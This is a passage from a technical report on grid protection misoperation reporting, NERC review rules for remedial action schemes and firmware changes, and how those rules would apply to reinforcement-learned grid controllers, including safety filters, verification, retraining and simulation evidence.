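Human error caused 43% of misoperations across all regions in 2024. Incorrect settings accounted for 26%, and 9% came from mistakes that workers left behind after maintenance or construction. The rest of the human errors were in design and logic. In the west, 17 of the 53 misoperations in the last quarter of 2025 came from incorrect settings, 11 from relay failures and 10 from mistakes left behind by workers. Cauley described internal relay failures as rare in his 2011 letter, but relay failures and malfunctions are now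 one of the two leading causes nationally.

In Texas, 17% of misoperations in 2025 had no known cause, and Texas RE reports that this category is growing. Owners there had completed or started corrective action for about 70% of the year's misoperations.

Every misoperation also counts equally in the rate, however serious it is. Six of the 53 in the west were failures to trip or slow trips, which WECC considers worse than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the grid for longer. Six was more than in a typical quarter, but WECC still rated the quarter green, its favourable rating, because the overall rate was low.

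NERC therefore also gives each misoperation an impact score of up to 1, based on the voltage, the equipment, the cause and the type of error. An unknown cause raises the score because the problem is more likely to recur. A 2024 misoperation in ReliabilityFirst's region scored 0.94. An earlier mistake by workers had prevented the protection from disconnecting a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. Misoperations have become slightly rarer, but the median score has barely changed in five years, so they are not noticeably less serious.

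None of these figures is a misoperation rate for remedial action schemes, and nobody could calculate a comparable rate from the information that owners must provide. PRC-004 excludes these schemes, and PRC-012-2 requires owners to report only deficient results. The reliability coordinator's database does not have to record how often each scheme has operated.

### Classifying incidents by their consequences

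European grid operators classify incidents by their effect on the grid, not by whether a relay should have operated. ENTSO-E's scale runs from 0 for minor anomalies to 3 for the most serious incidents, such as blackouts. The criteria include lost demand, lost generation and abnormal frequency or voltage. An expert panel investigates incidents at levels 2 and 3.

A relay that needlessly trips a lightly loaded line is a misoperation in North America, but it may have too little effect to count on the European scale. A serious incident can also happen without a misoperation. In Spain and Portugal, load shedding followed the rules and still made the voltage problem worse. PRC-012-2's fourth question could catch a case like that, because it covers harmful effects even when the scheme responded as designed.

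North America classifies events by severity, in addition to checking individual relay operations. The lowest category includes the unexpected loss of three or more lines, generators or other facilities from a common cause, so the false trip at the four-unit station might qualify. NERC found that misoperations contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission events that companies reported in 2024, compared with 46 of 70 the year before. A much larger event affected Wyoming and South Dakota in the last quarter of 2025, the same quarter in which WECC rated misoperations green. Many lines and generators tripped, and frequency was unstable for 12 minutes.

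A European panel, such as the one that investigated the Iberian blackout, is more independent than a North American owner investigating its own equipment. But panels can study only a few incidents, and their recommendations are voluntary. Owners investigate many small errors and must carry out their own corrective action plans.

### Whether reporting reduces misoperations

The clearest improvement is in ReliabilityFirst's region, where misoperations fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. ReliabilityFirst partly credits its quarterly reviews, in which engineers from member companies check each other's reports. It also suggests that owners may have reduced human errors by updating old protection designs.

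All regions submit the same kinds of data, so comparing them cannot show whether reporting reduces misoperations. The misoperation rate still rose in the northeast in 2024 and in Texas in 2025. In the southeast, misoperations from human error fell by 34% in 2024 as engineers began sorting them into more detailed causes, but NERC says it is too soon to link the two. Reporting has probably helped where engineers studied individual cases, but the evidence is too weak to show by how much.

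Letting owners classify their own operations makes sense because they have the recordings and know the equipment. However, an owner that calls an operation correct avoids writing a corrective action plan. ReliabilityFirst reviews the reports and can question them, but it says owners often choose not to correct them, or forget to update them when they later find the cause. Some misoperations may therefore still be listed as "unknown" after their cause was found. These problems make small changes in the misoperation rate hard to interpret, though they don't show that owners deliberately hide errors.

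Under PRC-004, owners are penalised for late or missing investigations, not for the misoperation itself, so they have less reason to hide mistakes. But an honest investigation may reveal a violation of another standard, such as overdue maintenance. *Grid Under Pressure*, by the consultancy Charles River Associates, finds that penalties under NERC's standards, excluding those for cyber and physical security, are rising. If owners expect an investigation to lead to a large fine, they may be less willing to look closely.

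NERC publishes industry trends but does not report on individual companies. This confidentiality may make owners more candid, but it makes it harder for engineers elsewhere to learn from a particular case. Several owners in ReliabilityFirst's region investigated misoperations on capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and found incorrect wiring, wrong settings and a design limitation in some relays. Capacitor bank misoperations have been fairly steady in that region apart from a jump in 2023, but they are increasing across North America.

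NERC plans an annual report that could spread such lessons more widely. The first was due by the end of 2026 and would examine incorrect settings and relay failures in enough detail to help protection engineers, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026). NERC's working group is also considering a more detailed reporting form for early 2028, which would make some optional questions compulsory. The report and the form both concern protection systems, so an engineer designing a remedial action scheme would still have no national record of how similar schemes have failed.

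## Approving changes to schemes and controller models

Owners keep changing automatic controls after the controls are approved. They replace worn relays, adjust thresholds and install new firmware, any of which can introduce a mistake. ReliabilityFirst attributes 23 of the 133 misoperations in its region in 2024 to incorrect settings and 15 to errors that workers left behind. Owners would put off useful repairs if every small change needed a full review, but without any full reviews they could gradually turn an approved design into a different one.

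### Functional modifications

Under PRC-012-2, an owner needs a new review before putting a functional modification of a remedial action scheme into service. NERC lists five kinds:

- a change to the grid conditions or events that the scheme monitors
- a change to the actions it takes
- a hardware change beyond in-kind replacement, which means matching what the old components did
- a logic change beyond correcting existing errors
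- the addition or removal of redundancy

The table applies this list, along with NERC's own borderline cases, to the four-unit scheme.

| Change | New review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an old relay with a programmable one that uses only the same functions | No | In-kind replacement |
| Install the same programmable relay and use it to add logic | Yes | New logic |
| Fix a programming error so that the scheme matches its approved design | No | Corrects an existing error |
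| Lower the arming level from 700 to 650 MW | No | Only a threshold changes |
| Monitor a third line | Yes | New monitored condition and new logic |
| Remove one of the two controllers | Yes | Less redundancy |

The third line could appear without the station's owner doing anything. In NERC's example, a utility taps one of two lines to supply new customers, which leaves three lines whose loss could require a cut in generation. The owner then has to add inputs that show the new lines' status and logic that recognises each outage. But only a change to the scheme counts as a functional modification. If the owner doesn't change the scheme, it may be wrong for the new grid until the planning coordinator's next five-yearly evaluation.

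According to Henneberg and Erwin, the review can cover just the modification if the owner supplies enough background on the rest of the scheme. However, NERC counts the five years to the next evaluation from the date the modification is approved. If the planning coordinator evaluates a scheme in 2026 and the owner gets a small modification approved in 2030, the next full evaluation might not be due until 2035.

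Owners have good reason to submit a change for review when they are unsure whether it counts as a functional modification, because putting a functionally modified scheme into service without submitting it is always a violation at the highest severity level.

### When a threshold matters

NERC exempts changes to "pickup levels", the values at which a scheme arms or acts, from review if nothing else in the scheme has to change. Its examples include an arming level that falls from 500 to 450 MW and a load-shedding trigger that rises from 1,000 to 1,100 amps. The exemption is practical because a review can take four months, during which the old threshold would stay in service.

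But an owner can easily overlook the condition that nothing else has to change. Suppose the owner of the four-unit station lowers the arming level to 650 MW because each line can now carry only that much. When the station produces 900 MW, or 225 MW per unit, the scheme arms two units in case one fails to trip. If one does fail, 675 MW remains on the line, which is within the old 700 MW limit but above the new one. To tolerate that failure, the scheme has to arm three units at that output, and this change to its actions needs a review.

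A bigger change could disable the scheme. The station never produces more than 1,200 MW, so the scheme would never arm if its arming level were 1,250 MW. Retiring a scheme requires approval, but NERC's exemption sets no limit on how far an owner can move a threshold. The reliability coordinator approved the original arming level but may never hear of a later change. A functional test should reveal the problem, but the next one could be six years away. The coordinator could close this gap by approving a range, such as 600 to 700 MW, and letting the owner adjust the threshold within it.

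The exemption is also hard to apply to a scheme with many parameters. The arming levels at Jim Bridger, for example, depend on coefficients that change with the season. NERC does not explain whether changing these coefficients counts as changing pickup levels, even though it could alter the scheme's response to many events at once. Retraining a learned controller would raise the same question for far more parameters.

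### Firmware updates

NERC lists five kinds of functional modification without mentioning firmware. A firmware update that fixes an error or leaves a relay's functions unchanged would probably not need a review. For a relay with several functions, the owner explains in its original submission how it handles updates, but does not have to submit each update.

Even an update with no new functions can disrupt a scheme. The release notes in GE Vernova's *UR Family Firmware 5.80* warn that upgrading a relay from version 5.80 or 5.81 to version 5.84 may reset its settings to factory defaults. Technicians should save the settings first and reload them afterwards. Major releases can also change the relay's memory map, the numbered locations from which other devices read its data. If a scheme's controller keeps reading the old location, it could receive the wrong measurement.

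Some relays restart when a technician revises their settings. In *NERC Lessons Learned*, a presentation to PJM's operating committee, Hatch (2022) passes on advice for preventing unwanted operations during these restarts. The advice followed a case in which a relay that backs up a circuit breaker operated unexpectedly. The manufacturer found that the relay's memory had become corrupted.

Testing an update beforehand helps only if the test system resembles the real one. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes antivirus software that froze the servers of an energy management system, a flaw that had not shown up on the test servers because they handled much less file traffic. The guide also summarises a 2023 lesson in which, after a scheduled quarterly update, an error in translating the system's model caused automatic generation control software to send invalid set-points to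 power plants, and the area control error moved outside its expected range. BAL-001-2 would count the resulting deviations in the area's score, but it does not require anyone outside the company to approve such an update.

### The August 2017 separation

On 9 August 2017, a transmission company was preparing to replace a disconnect switch on a 500 kV line, with a temporary bypass to keep the line in service. A technician assumed the switch was open and flipped an auxiliary relay that reports its position to other equipment, to make the switch appear closed. According to NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018), the switch was already closed, so the change made it appear open. The technician had not checked the switch or the labels on the relay.

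The line went back into service early the next morning. The false signal turned on protection meant for the short section of conductor that stays live when a line is disconnected. This protection treats a large flow as a fault. The signal also stopped the company's remedial action scheme from detecting the loss of the line. The company received no alarm about this.

By midday the flow had grown enough for the protection to trip the healthy line. The scheme was correctly armed to disconnect three other lines, some generation and several large industrial customers, but it did not operate as designed. One of the three lines stayed in service for 58 seconds, until its overvoltage protection tripped it. A large part of the company's grid separated, generators tripped and customers lost power.

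The technician changed the position of a relay rather than a numerical setting or firmware, but this still changed what the scheme could detect. PRC-012-2 was not yet in force, and it might not have led to a review anyway, because the technician believed the change would keep the protection working properly. NERC suggested an alarm for when part of a scheme is inadvertently blocked, which would help even if nobody realises they have modified the scheme.

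Old firmware also contributed. A relay on another line tripped at about 61.7 Hz because of a design limitation, and the manufacturer said that a setting in newer firmware could have prevented this. A review process that discourages updates can therefore cause problems too.

### Changes at power plants

Two North American standards cover changes to a generator's controls. FAC-002-4 applies before a change and MOD-026-2 applies afterwards.

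FAC-002-4 concerns "qualified changes", which planners have to study because these changes can affect grid reliability. According to TRC's *Changes Coming to NERC Facility Interconnection Processes*, the revision was meant to clarify that owners should notify the affected organisations before making such a change. The previous version used the phrase "materially modify". FERC explains that this resembled "material modification" in its own connection rules, which refers only to changes that affect other generators waiting to connect.

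Each planning coordinator publishes its own definition of a qualified change. NERC's *DRAFT Implementation Guidance for Reliability Standard FAC-002-4* (2022) offers examples but leaves coordinators to decide what suits their region. In Texas, Yan's *ERCOT Region FAC-002-4 Qualified Change Definition* (2025) refers power plant owners to a section of ERCOT's planning guide. The same change could therefore need a study in one region but not in another.

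MOD-026-2 covers the models that planners use. NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), the August draft that preceded FERC's approval of the standard, applies to changes in hardware, software, firmware, control modes and settings. If a change alters how the plant responds to disturbances, the owner has 180 days to supply an updated model with evidence that it matches the plant.

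If the owner of a solar plant installs such an update on 1 March, the new model is due by 28 August. The planner then has 90 days to evaluate it. If the planner rejects it on 26 November, the owner has until 24 February to respond. Planners could therefore go almost a year without an accepted model of the updated plant, even if everyone meets the deadlines.

The owner also has to realise that the plant's response has changed. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) explains that engineers cannot confidently use small tests to predict how an inverter will respond to a large disturbance, because different control and protection functions may take over. GE Vernova's *NERC MOD-026-2 requirements* says that finding a plant's current software versions and settings can take much longer than testing the plant. Williams, in *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027*, warns that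 smaller owners in particular rely too heavily on outside firms for this work.

Settings can differ even within one plant. ESIG's *November 25 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) describes a plant where one group of inverters unexpectedly received different settings from the rest. The owner's checks caught the error quickly. The presenters recommended better control of firmware and software updates, and standard alerts when settings change.

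In the European Union, Regulation 2016/631, the network code on connecting generators, largely exempts plants that already existed when it took effect. Owners of larger plants must notify the grid operator before modernising a plant or replacing equipment in a way that affects the plant's technical capabilities. If the operator thinks the plant needs a new connection agreement, the national regulator decides whether it does and which of the code's requirements will apply. This is a sensible way to bring old plants up to date, but it gives owners a reason to describe a modernisation as a repair.

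### Comparing the triggers

The table compares these rules with those for reserve providers and automatic generation control. Nordic prequalification can be stricter about settings than PRC-012-2, because new governor settings can require a full set of new tests.

| Rule | What triggers a new check | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-012-2 | Changed parts or logic | Before the change takes effect |
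| FAC-002-4 | A change that could affect reliability, as the planning coordinator defines it | Before the change |
| MOD-026-2 | Changed behaviour | Up to 180 days after the change for the new model, then 90 days for the planner |
| EU connection code | Changed parts that affect the plant's capabilities | Before the change |
| Nordic prequalification | Changed behaviour of the reserve | After the change, through new tests |
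| French prequalification of pools (2021) | More than 10% of the units changed | After the change, through new tests |
| BAL-001-2 | None | Continuous measurement of results |

A firmware update could fail to set off any of the three kinds of trigger (changed parts, changed logic and changed behaviour). Suppose an inverter trips below 57 Hz, and an update shortens the period over which it measures frequency from six cycles to one. If a short circuit delays the voltage wave by 20 degrees, the inverter measures 59.4 Hz and stays connected with the old firmware. With the new firmware, it measures less than 57 Hz and trips, as inverters did at Blue Cut.

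A rule based on changed parts would not apply, because the inverter is the same. Such a rule is easy to enforce, since an inspector can see a new relay, but it can miss software changes. It can also cause unnecessary work when a new part behaves exactly like the old one.

A rule based on changed logic might not apply either, because the inverter still trips below 57 Hz and only a number has changed. Applying the rule also requires someone to read the logic. If the manufacturer keeps its code secret, the owner may have only the release notes.

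A rule based on changed behaviour comes closest to what matters for the grid, and it should cover this update. But the inverter would behave almost normally until the next severe fault, so the owner might not know anything had changed. The owner would have to test the update to find out whether it altered the plant's response, yet MOD-026-2 requires new evidence only if the response changed.

Owners could instead report every new software version and run the old and new versions through the same set of simulated disturbances. A full review would be necessary only if the results differed by more than an agreed amount. Most routine updates would not need a full review, but the tests would detect the shorter measuring period only if one of the disturbances included a sudden shift in the voltage wave.

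## Applying these rules to a learned controller

### How a controller learns in a simulator

Researchers usually train grid controllers by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulated grid and adjusts the controller to earn a higher score. To train a load-shedding controller, the software repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. The simulator starts the grid at a random level of demand and disconnects a generator.
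2. Several times a second, the controller receives measurements such as frequency and voltage and chooses how much load to disconnect. Early in training, its choices are close to random.
3. The simulator calculates the effects and deducts points for low frequency and for each megawatt shed.
4. The training software slightly changes the numbers in the controller's neural network, so that actions with good scores become more likely.

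Engineers write the scoring rule instead of the control rule, and they can get the scoring rule wrong. Suppose a grid is 2,000 MW short, and the score falls by one point for each megawatt shed and by 10,000 points for a blackout. The controller learns to shed about 2,000 MW. If a blackout lowered the score by only 1,500 points, the controller would learn to shed nothing.

Engineers also have to choose the disturbances used in training. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) describes training a controller with 60,000 simulated episodes on a grid with nine buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The researchers had no representative records of how real loads vary, so they chose the size of the random load changes themselves. They allowed each load at most one large jump per episode, so the training never included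 a second large jump in the same load during an episode.

### Results on test grids

An early paper, *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang et al., 2019), trained controllers to brake generators and to shed load when voltage was low. One of its test grids was a 39-bus, 10-generator model of New England that researchers still use. *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied reinforcement learning to shedding load when frequency was low, using a 68-bus grid.

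*Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026), from Xi'an Jiaotong University and the State Grid Corporation of China, combines load shedding with changes in plant output. On the 39-bus grid, the controller kept frequency above 59.58 Hz and voltage within 6.7% of normal, so it handled both problems that arose in Spain and Portugal. It also coped with faults at locations not included in its training, communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds, and demand between 90% and 110% of normal. This demand range is narrow compared with the swings in South Australia.

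A learned controller does not always do much better than a simple rule. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025), a controller that set generator output prevented collapse in 97.8% of 1,000 simulated runs on a 118-bus grid. Keeping every generator at half power prevented it in 97.0%, and a difference that small could be chance. On a 14-bus grid, the learned controller had a clearer lead, 95.5% to 85.6%. Results from small grids can mislead. Running every generator at full power worked in 93.3% of runs on the 14-bus grid but only 8.4% on the 118-bus grid.

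*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) tested a learned version of automatic generation control on a 140-bus model of northeastern North America. The learned controller trained on 12 simulated hours of a conventional controller's operation and set the output of 48 generators. Its accumulated area control error was over 99% lower than the conventional controller's, which was already close to zero. The simulator kept power in balance at every step whatever the controller did, so the comparison gives little evidence of which one would control a real grid better.

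In Shamseldein's study, a filter checked every action the learned controller proposed and handed control to the conventional controller if it found a problem. The filter rejected 1.6% of proposals at the low inertia used for the main tests, but 99.9% at the grid's original, higher inertia. The original inertia constant, about 5.2 seconds, was within the range of 3 to 8 seconds included in the training data. An owner's statement that training covered certain conditions is therefore weak evidence that the controller works in them.

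Shamseldein also simulated the loss of 20 generators and 20 lines, one at a time. Frequency stayed normal after every generator loss. The simulator could not find a solution for 19 of the 20 line losses, so the study does not show how the controller would respond to them.

### Filters that block actions

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, measured how much a filter helps a controller that switches lines on a 14-bus grid. In 20 tests with a line out of service, the learned controller alone kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps out of 200. With a filter that simulated each action one step ahead, it averaged 158. A two-level controller with the same kind of filter lasted all 200. But on a larger grid, the unfiltered controller also lasted all 200 steps. The paper contains a drafting note about missing charts,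 so its results deserve only modest weight.

A filter is limited by the accuracy of its model of the grid. Malik's filter used the same simulator that ran the tests, so its model was more accurate than any real control room's could be. Shamseldein's filter treats all the generators as one large machine. It can therefore predict a fall in the whole grid's frequency, but not two groups of generators falling out of step, which is how South Australia separated from the rest of the grid in 2016.

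Kilembe and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning adaptive under-frequency load shedding for frequency control*, use a simpler safeguard. They let the learned controller shed load first and keep the conventional relays in service as a last resort. They warn that learned methods can worsen an extreme event outside their training. The relays can shed more load if the controller sheds too little, but they cannot undo the damage if it sheds too much.

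### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification tries to prove that a neural network meets a requirement for every input in a given range, including untested ones. Many networks consist of neurons that either output zero or pass on a weighted sum of their inputs. An exact method treats each neuron as an on–off switch and searches for the combination of switch settings that violates the requirement most.

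*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that exact verification methods generally work only for moderately sized networks with simple requirements. Twenty neurons have about a million on–off combinations, and the network in Kilembe's *Application of Machine Learning for Power System Frequency Stability* (2025), with three layers of 400 neurons, has more than 10³⁶⁰. Verification software can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the search still becomes impractical as networks grow. A faster method, CROWN, calculates limits that the output cannot exceed, but these can be so loose that a safe network fails the check.

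Grid size also matters. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) uses formal proofs for small power systems but relies on tests for medium-sized ones.

Some useful controllers are small enough to verify. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) uses a network with 20 hidden neurons to return frequency to normal on the 39-bus grid. The network's structure guarantees that its output never decreases when its input increases, so nobody has to search for exceptions.

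Even a perfect proof covers only the neural network. It could show that a controller always trips at least two units when the flow exceeds 1,000 MW, but not that tripping two units is enough to keep the grid stable.

### AI in grid operation today

All of these controllers ran in simulations. Shamseldein calls the use of deep reinforcement learning in real control rooms "virtually non-existent", and *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to safety limits and rare emergencies.

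Grid operators describe more modest uses. In August 2025, ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and to detect unusual market prices. PJM (2024) concluded from its own experiments that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

*Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, describes AI as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators, and recommends that an operator review each result before anyone makes a decision. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024), an overview from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also says that people should be able to validate what AI proposes. Human review is sensible for a forecast, but the Jim Bridger scheme must trip a generator within 83 milliseconds, which is too fast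 for anyone to review the decision.

Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that autonomous protection and other high-consequence uses of AI may need a fallback and conditions for manual control. They found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and expect standards to develop more slowly than its use.

In its August 2026 draft plan, NERC says that most standards work over the next three years will concern computational loads, cloud technologies and AI tools. But none of the nine projects it expected to finish drafting in 2026 is about AI tools. Dziho advises companies to fit AI into NERC's existing standards, and for a remedial action scheme the relevant standard is PRC-012-2.

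### A neural network at the four-unit station

Suppose the owner of the four-unit station replaces part of its scheme with a neural network. The sensors, the 700 MW arming level and the rule that detects an open line stay the same, but the network now chooses how many units to trip.

The owner hopes to trip fewer generating units. When the station produces 1,000 MW, the fixed logic trips three 250 MW units, including the spare. On a cold day, when one line can carry 800 MW, tripping two would be enough. Engineers could write a rule for temperature alone. A neural network is more attractive if the safe limit depends on temperature, voltage, nearby lines and other plants all at once.

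The scheme is still a remedial action scheme because it responds automatically to a condition that engineers chose in advance. It does not qualify as limited impact, because the units could fall out of step if it failed.

The definition would be harder to apply if the network also decided when to act. Nobody would have written down the "predetermined" conditions, and an owner might argue that PRC-012-2 did not apply. That argument would exempt a scheme from review because it was hard to understand, so it makes more sense to treat the conditions as predetermined once training has ended and the network's weights are fixed. This reading would not cover a controller that keeps learning in service, because its conditions could change after approval.

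In *Real-Time Adaptive Load Shedding Using Dual DDQN*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train load-shedding controllers together and then install them at separate load buses. NERC excludes distributed load shedding from PRC-012-2 partly because one faulty relay makes little difference. That reason no longer holds if every relay runs a network from the same training, because they could all make the same mistake.

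### Reviewing a rule that nobody can read

The reliability coordinator has to check that the scheme's logic matches each event to the correct action. The owner could submit every parameter of the neural network, but reviewers could not read a rule from them. Planners have a similar problem with compiled inverter models, but a learned controller at the station would decide which action to take.

Reviewers can instead examine what the network does. If its only inputs are which line has opened and the output of each unit, they can test every combination, with output varied in steps of 10 MW. Four units with 31 levels each and two possible lines give about 1.8 million cases. An ordinary computer could run them quickly and list any that leave too much power on the remaining line.

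Checking every case becomes impractical as the owner adds inputs, but the extra measurements are the main reason to use a network. Ten more measurements with 31 levels each would raise the number of cases to about 1.5 × 10²¹. At a million cases per second, the check would take nearly 50 million years.

### Limits on the network's choice

The owner can avoid checking every case by adding written logic that limits the network's actions. Suppose this logic never lets the scheme trip more than 900 MW, and studies show that the grid can withstand losing that much. The scheme then passes the first failure test even with the worst output the network could produce, provided the limit works. Reviewers can check a few lines of written logic much more easily than a network.

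A maximum does not help with the second failure test, because the network could still trip too few units. The written logic therefore also needs a minimum, which is enough units to bring the flow below 700 MW, plus one spare. The table shows the choices left to the network if all four units produce the same amount.

| Station output | Minimum, including a spare | Maximum within 900 MW | Choices left |
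|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MW | 2 units | 4 units | 2, 3 or 4 units |
| 900 MW | 2 units | 4 units | 2, 3 or 4 units |
| 1,000 MW | 3 units | 3 units | Only which 3 units |
| 1,200 MW | 3 units | 3 units | Only which 3 units |

An outer limit makes review possible, but it removes most of the network's value. Above about 933 MW, the network can't change the number of units tripped. It also can't trip fewer units on a cold day, because the minimum is based on the line carrying only 700 MW. The owner could write a lower minimum for cold weather, but then the written rule would allow fewer units to be tripped without the network.

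Looser limits on a learned controller leave more room for improvement, but reviewers then need more evidence about the network. A reasonable compromise is to let the controller choose freely only where studies show that every permitted choice is safe.

### Three copies of the same network

The station's two controllers protect against broken equipment, and three voting controllers would also protect against a false trip by one of them. Neither arrangement protects against a mistake in the neural network if every controller runs a copy of the same one, because all the copies produce the same output from the same measurements.

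Voting among three controllers removes nearly all hardware failures but doesn't correct mistakes made by the neural network they share. If each controller independently breaks down in 1 operation in 100, a majority fails about 3 times in 10,000. If the shared network also makes a wrong choice in 1 situation in 100, the vote is wrong about 103 times in 10,000.

PRC-012-2 would not necessarily reveal that a learned controller trips too few units, because the standard's failure tests concern a single malfunctioning component, and the controller has not malfunctioned in that sense. The coordinator would have to raise the problem in its general review.

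The owner could train three networks separately. They would make fewer of the same mistakes, but any error in the simulator would still affect all three. Their outputs would also differ more often, which can trip too many units, the problem PacifiCorp had to solve at Jim Bridger. A better backup would be a controller that runs the old written logic and takes over whenever its output differs from the learned controller's by more than an agreed amount.

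### Testing and investigating it

Technicians can run the functional test much as before, with a false "line open" signal. A few tests on either side of each threshold can cover every branch of written logic, but a network has no such branches, so the owner should also replay thousands of stored cases and compare the outputs with those recorded at approval. Technicians can confirm that nobody has altered the network by comparing its file with the approved copy.

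After a real operation, the owner must say whether the scheme "responded as designed". This answer would matter if, for example, a line opened while the station was producing 800 MW and the learned controller tripped all four units when two would have been enough. The scheme was right to act, it relieved the line, and the grid coped with the loss without obvious harm, so further investigation would depend on whether the owner judged that the scheme had responded as designed.

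If "the design" means the numbers in the network, the answer will be yes unless the computer breaks down, so the question is useless. If it means the best possible action, the owner may need weeks of simulation to identify it. Comparing the action with a written specification, such as "trip no more than one unit above the minimum", is more practical. The network failed by that standard. PRC-012-2 does not require such a specification, but the coordinator can ask for one before approval.

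Finding the cause of a mistake is harder with a network than with written logic, where an engineer can trace the decision to a line of code or a setting. The network's owner can replay the recorded measurements and change them one at a time, a method that ERCOT lists among the techniques for explaining AI. This might show that the network would have tripped only two units if the voltage had been 1% higher, but it would not show why training produced that result or where else the network makes the same mistake.

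### Retraining

The obvious remedy for a network's mistake is to add similar cases to the training data and retrain it. PRC-012-2 requires a review when a scheme's logic changes, but exempts changes to thresholds and corrections of existing errors. An owner could claim either exemption, since retraining changes only numbers, as adjusting a threshold does, and is meant to correct a mistake.

Neither argument is convincing. When an owner lowers an arming level from 700 to 650 MW, an engineer can work out which situations the change affects. Retraining a learned controller, however, can change its response in any situation, including those it previously handled well.

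Shamseldein's results show how much training runs can differ. The filter rejected 0.78% of proposals from the version used in the main comparison, 14% from a version retrained on the same full data set, and at least 95% from a version trained with different settings. Shamseldein attributes the differences between repeated runs to chance in training.

Retraining should therefore count as a functional modification unless the owner can show that it changed very little. The owner could run the old and new networks through the same stored cases and list every difference. If the only differences are in cases that the old network got wrong, the exemption for correcting errors is easier to justify. Otherwise the coordinator should review the new version. This review can take four months and would discourage frequent retraining.

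If retraining counts as a modification, each approved retraining restarts the planning coordinator's five-year deadline. If the owner retrains the network every year and gets each version approved, the next full evaluation might never come due. To prevent this, the deadline for learned controllers would have to run from the last full evaluation.

### What forty successful operations prove

If a learned controller has operated 40 times without a failure, its owner can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 7.5%. If it fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of 40 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 7.2%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of operations, which gives 3/40, or 7.5%.

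| Operations without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at two operations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 20 years |
| 300 | 1% | 150 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 years |

Even these figures hold only if future events resemble past ones. If all 40 operations happened in mild weather with every nearby line in service, they are weak evidence of how the controller would perform in a storm. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts each time the owner retrains the network.

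The same arithmetic applies to written logic, yet conventional schemes are approved without a 150-year wait. Reviewers can also read the logic. If a rule trips three units whenever the flow exceeds 933 MW, and it worked at 1,000 MW, there is good reason to expect the same response at 1,010 MW, whereas a neural network might respond differently.

A learned version of automatic generation control would build up a record much faster. If it acted every four seconds, it would make nearly 8 million decisions a year. Most of them would be small corrections on ordinary days, so the record would still contain few emergencies.

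### Filling the gap with simulation

Simulation can supply the missing cases. A computer could simulate 3,000 different disturbances in far less time than the real grid would take to produce 40. The simulations can include combinations of failures that the station may never experience, and engineers can repeat them all after every retraining. Regulators already accept this kind of evidence, since approval of a conventional scheme depends largely on simulated events.

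However, 3,000 successes show that the failure rate is below 0.1% in the simulator, not on the real grid. If the simulator leaves out the inverter behaviour that tripped solar plants at Blue Cut, all 3,000 cases leave it out too, and running more cases doesn't help.

This problem is worse for a learned controller because it also learned what to do from the simulator. Suppose on a cold day the simulated units stay in step with up to 760 MW on the remaining line, but the real limit is 730 MW. Leaving aside the spare, a network that loses points for each megawatt it trips will learn to trip one 250 MW unit when the station produces 1,000 MW. The remaining 750 MW is safe in every simulation but exceeds the real limit. An engineer who wrote a rule from the same studies might well have kept the round figure of 700 MW and avoided the problem without knowing about it.

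The owner can reduce this risk by testing the network in a simulator that a different team built, preferably one that contains the actual firmware of nearby inverters. Varying the simulator's assumptions during training should also help, although Shamseldein varied inertia and the controller still failed at inertia levels within the training range.

The owner could also run the network alongside the written logic for a year without connecting the network to the breakers. If the network calculated its planned response continuously, as the Jim Bridger controllers do, engineers could compare the two sets of planned responses whenever the station produced more than 700 MW. They would see how the network handles real measurements, including faulty ones, without waiting for a line to open. They still would not know whether the grid would have stayed stable after the trips the network selected.
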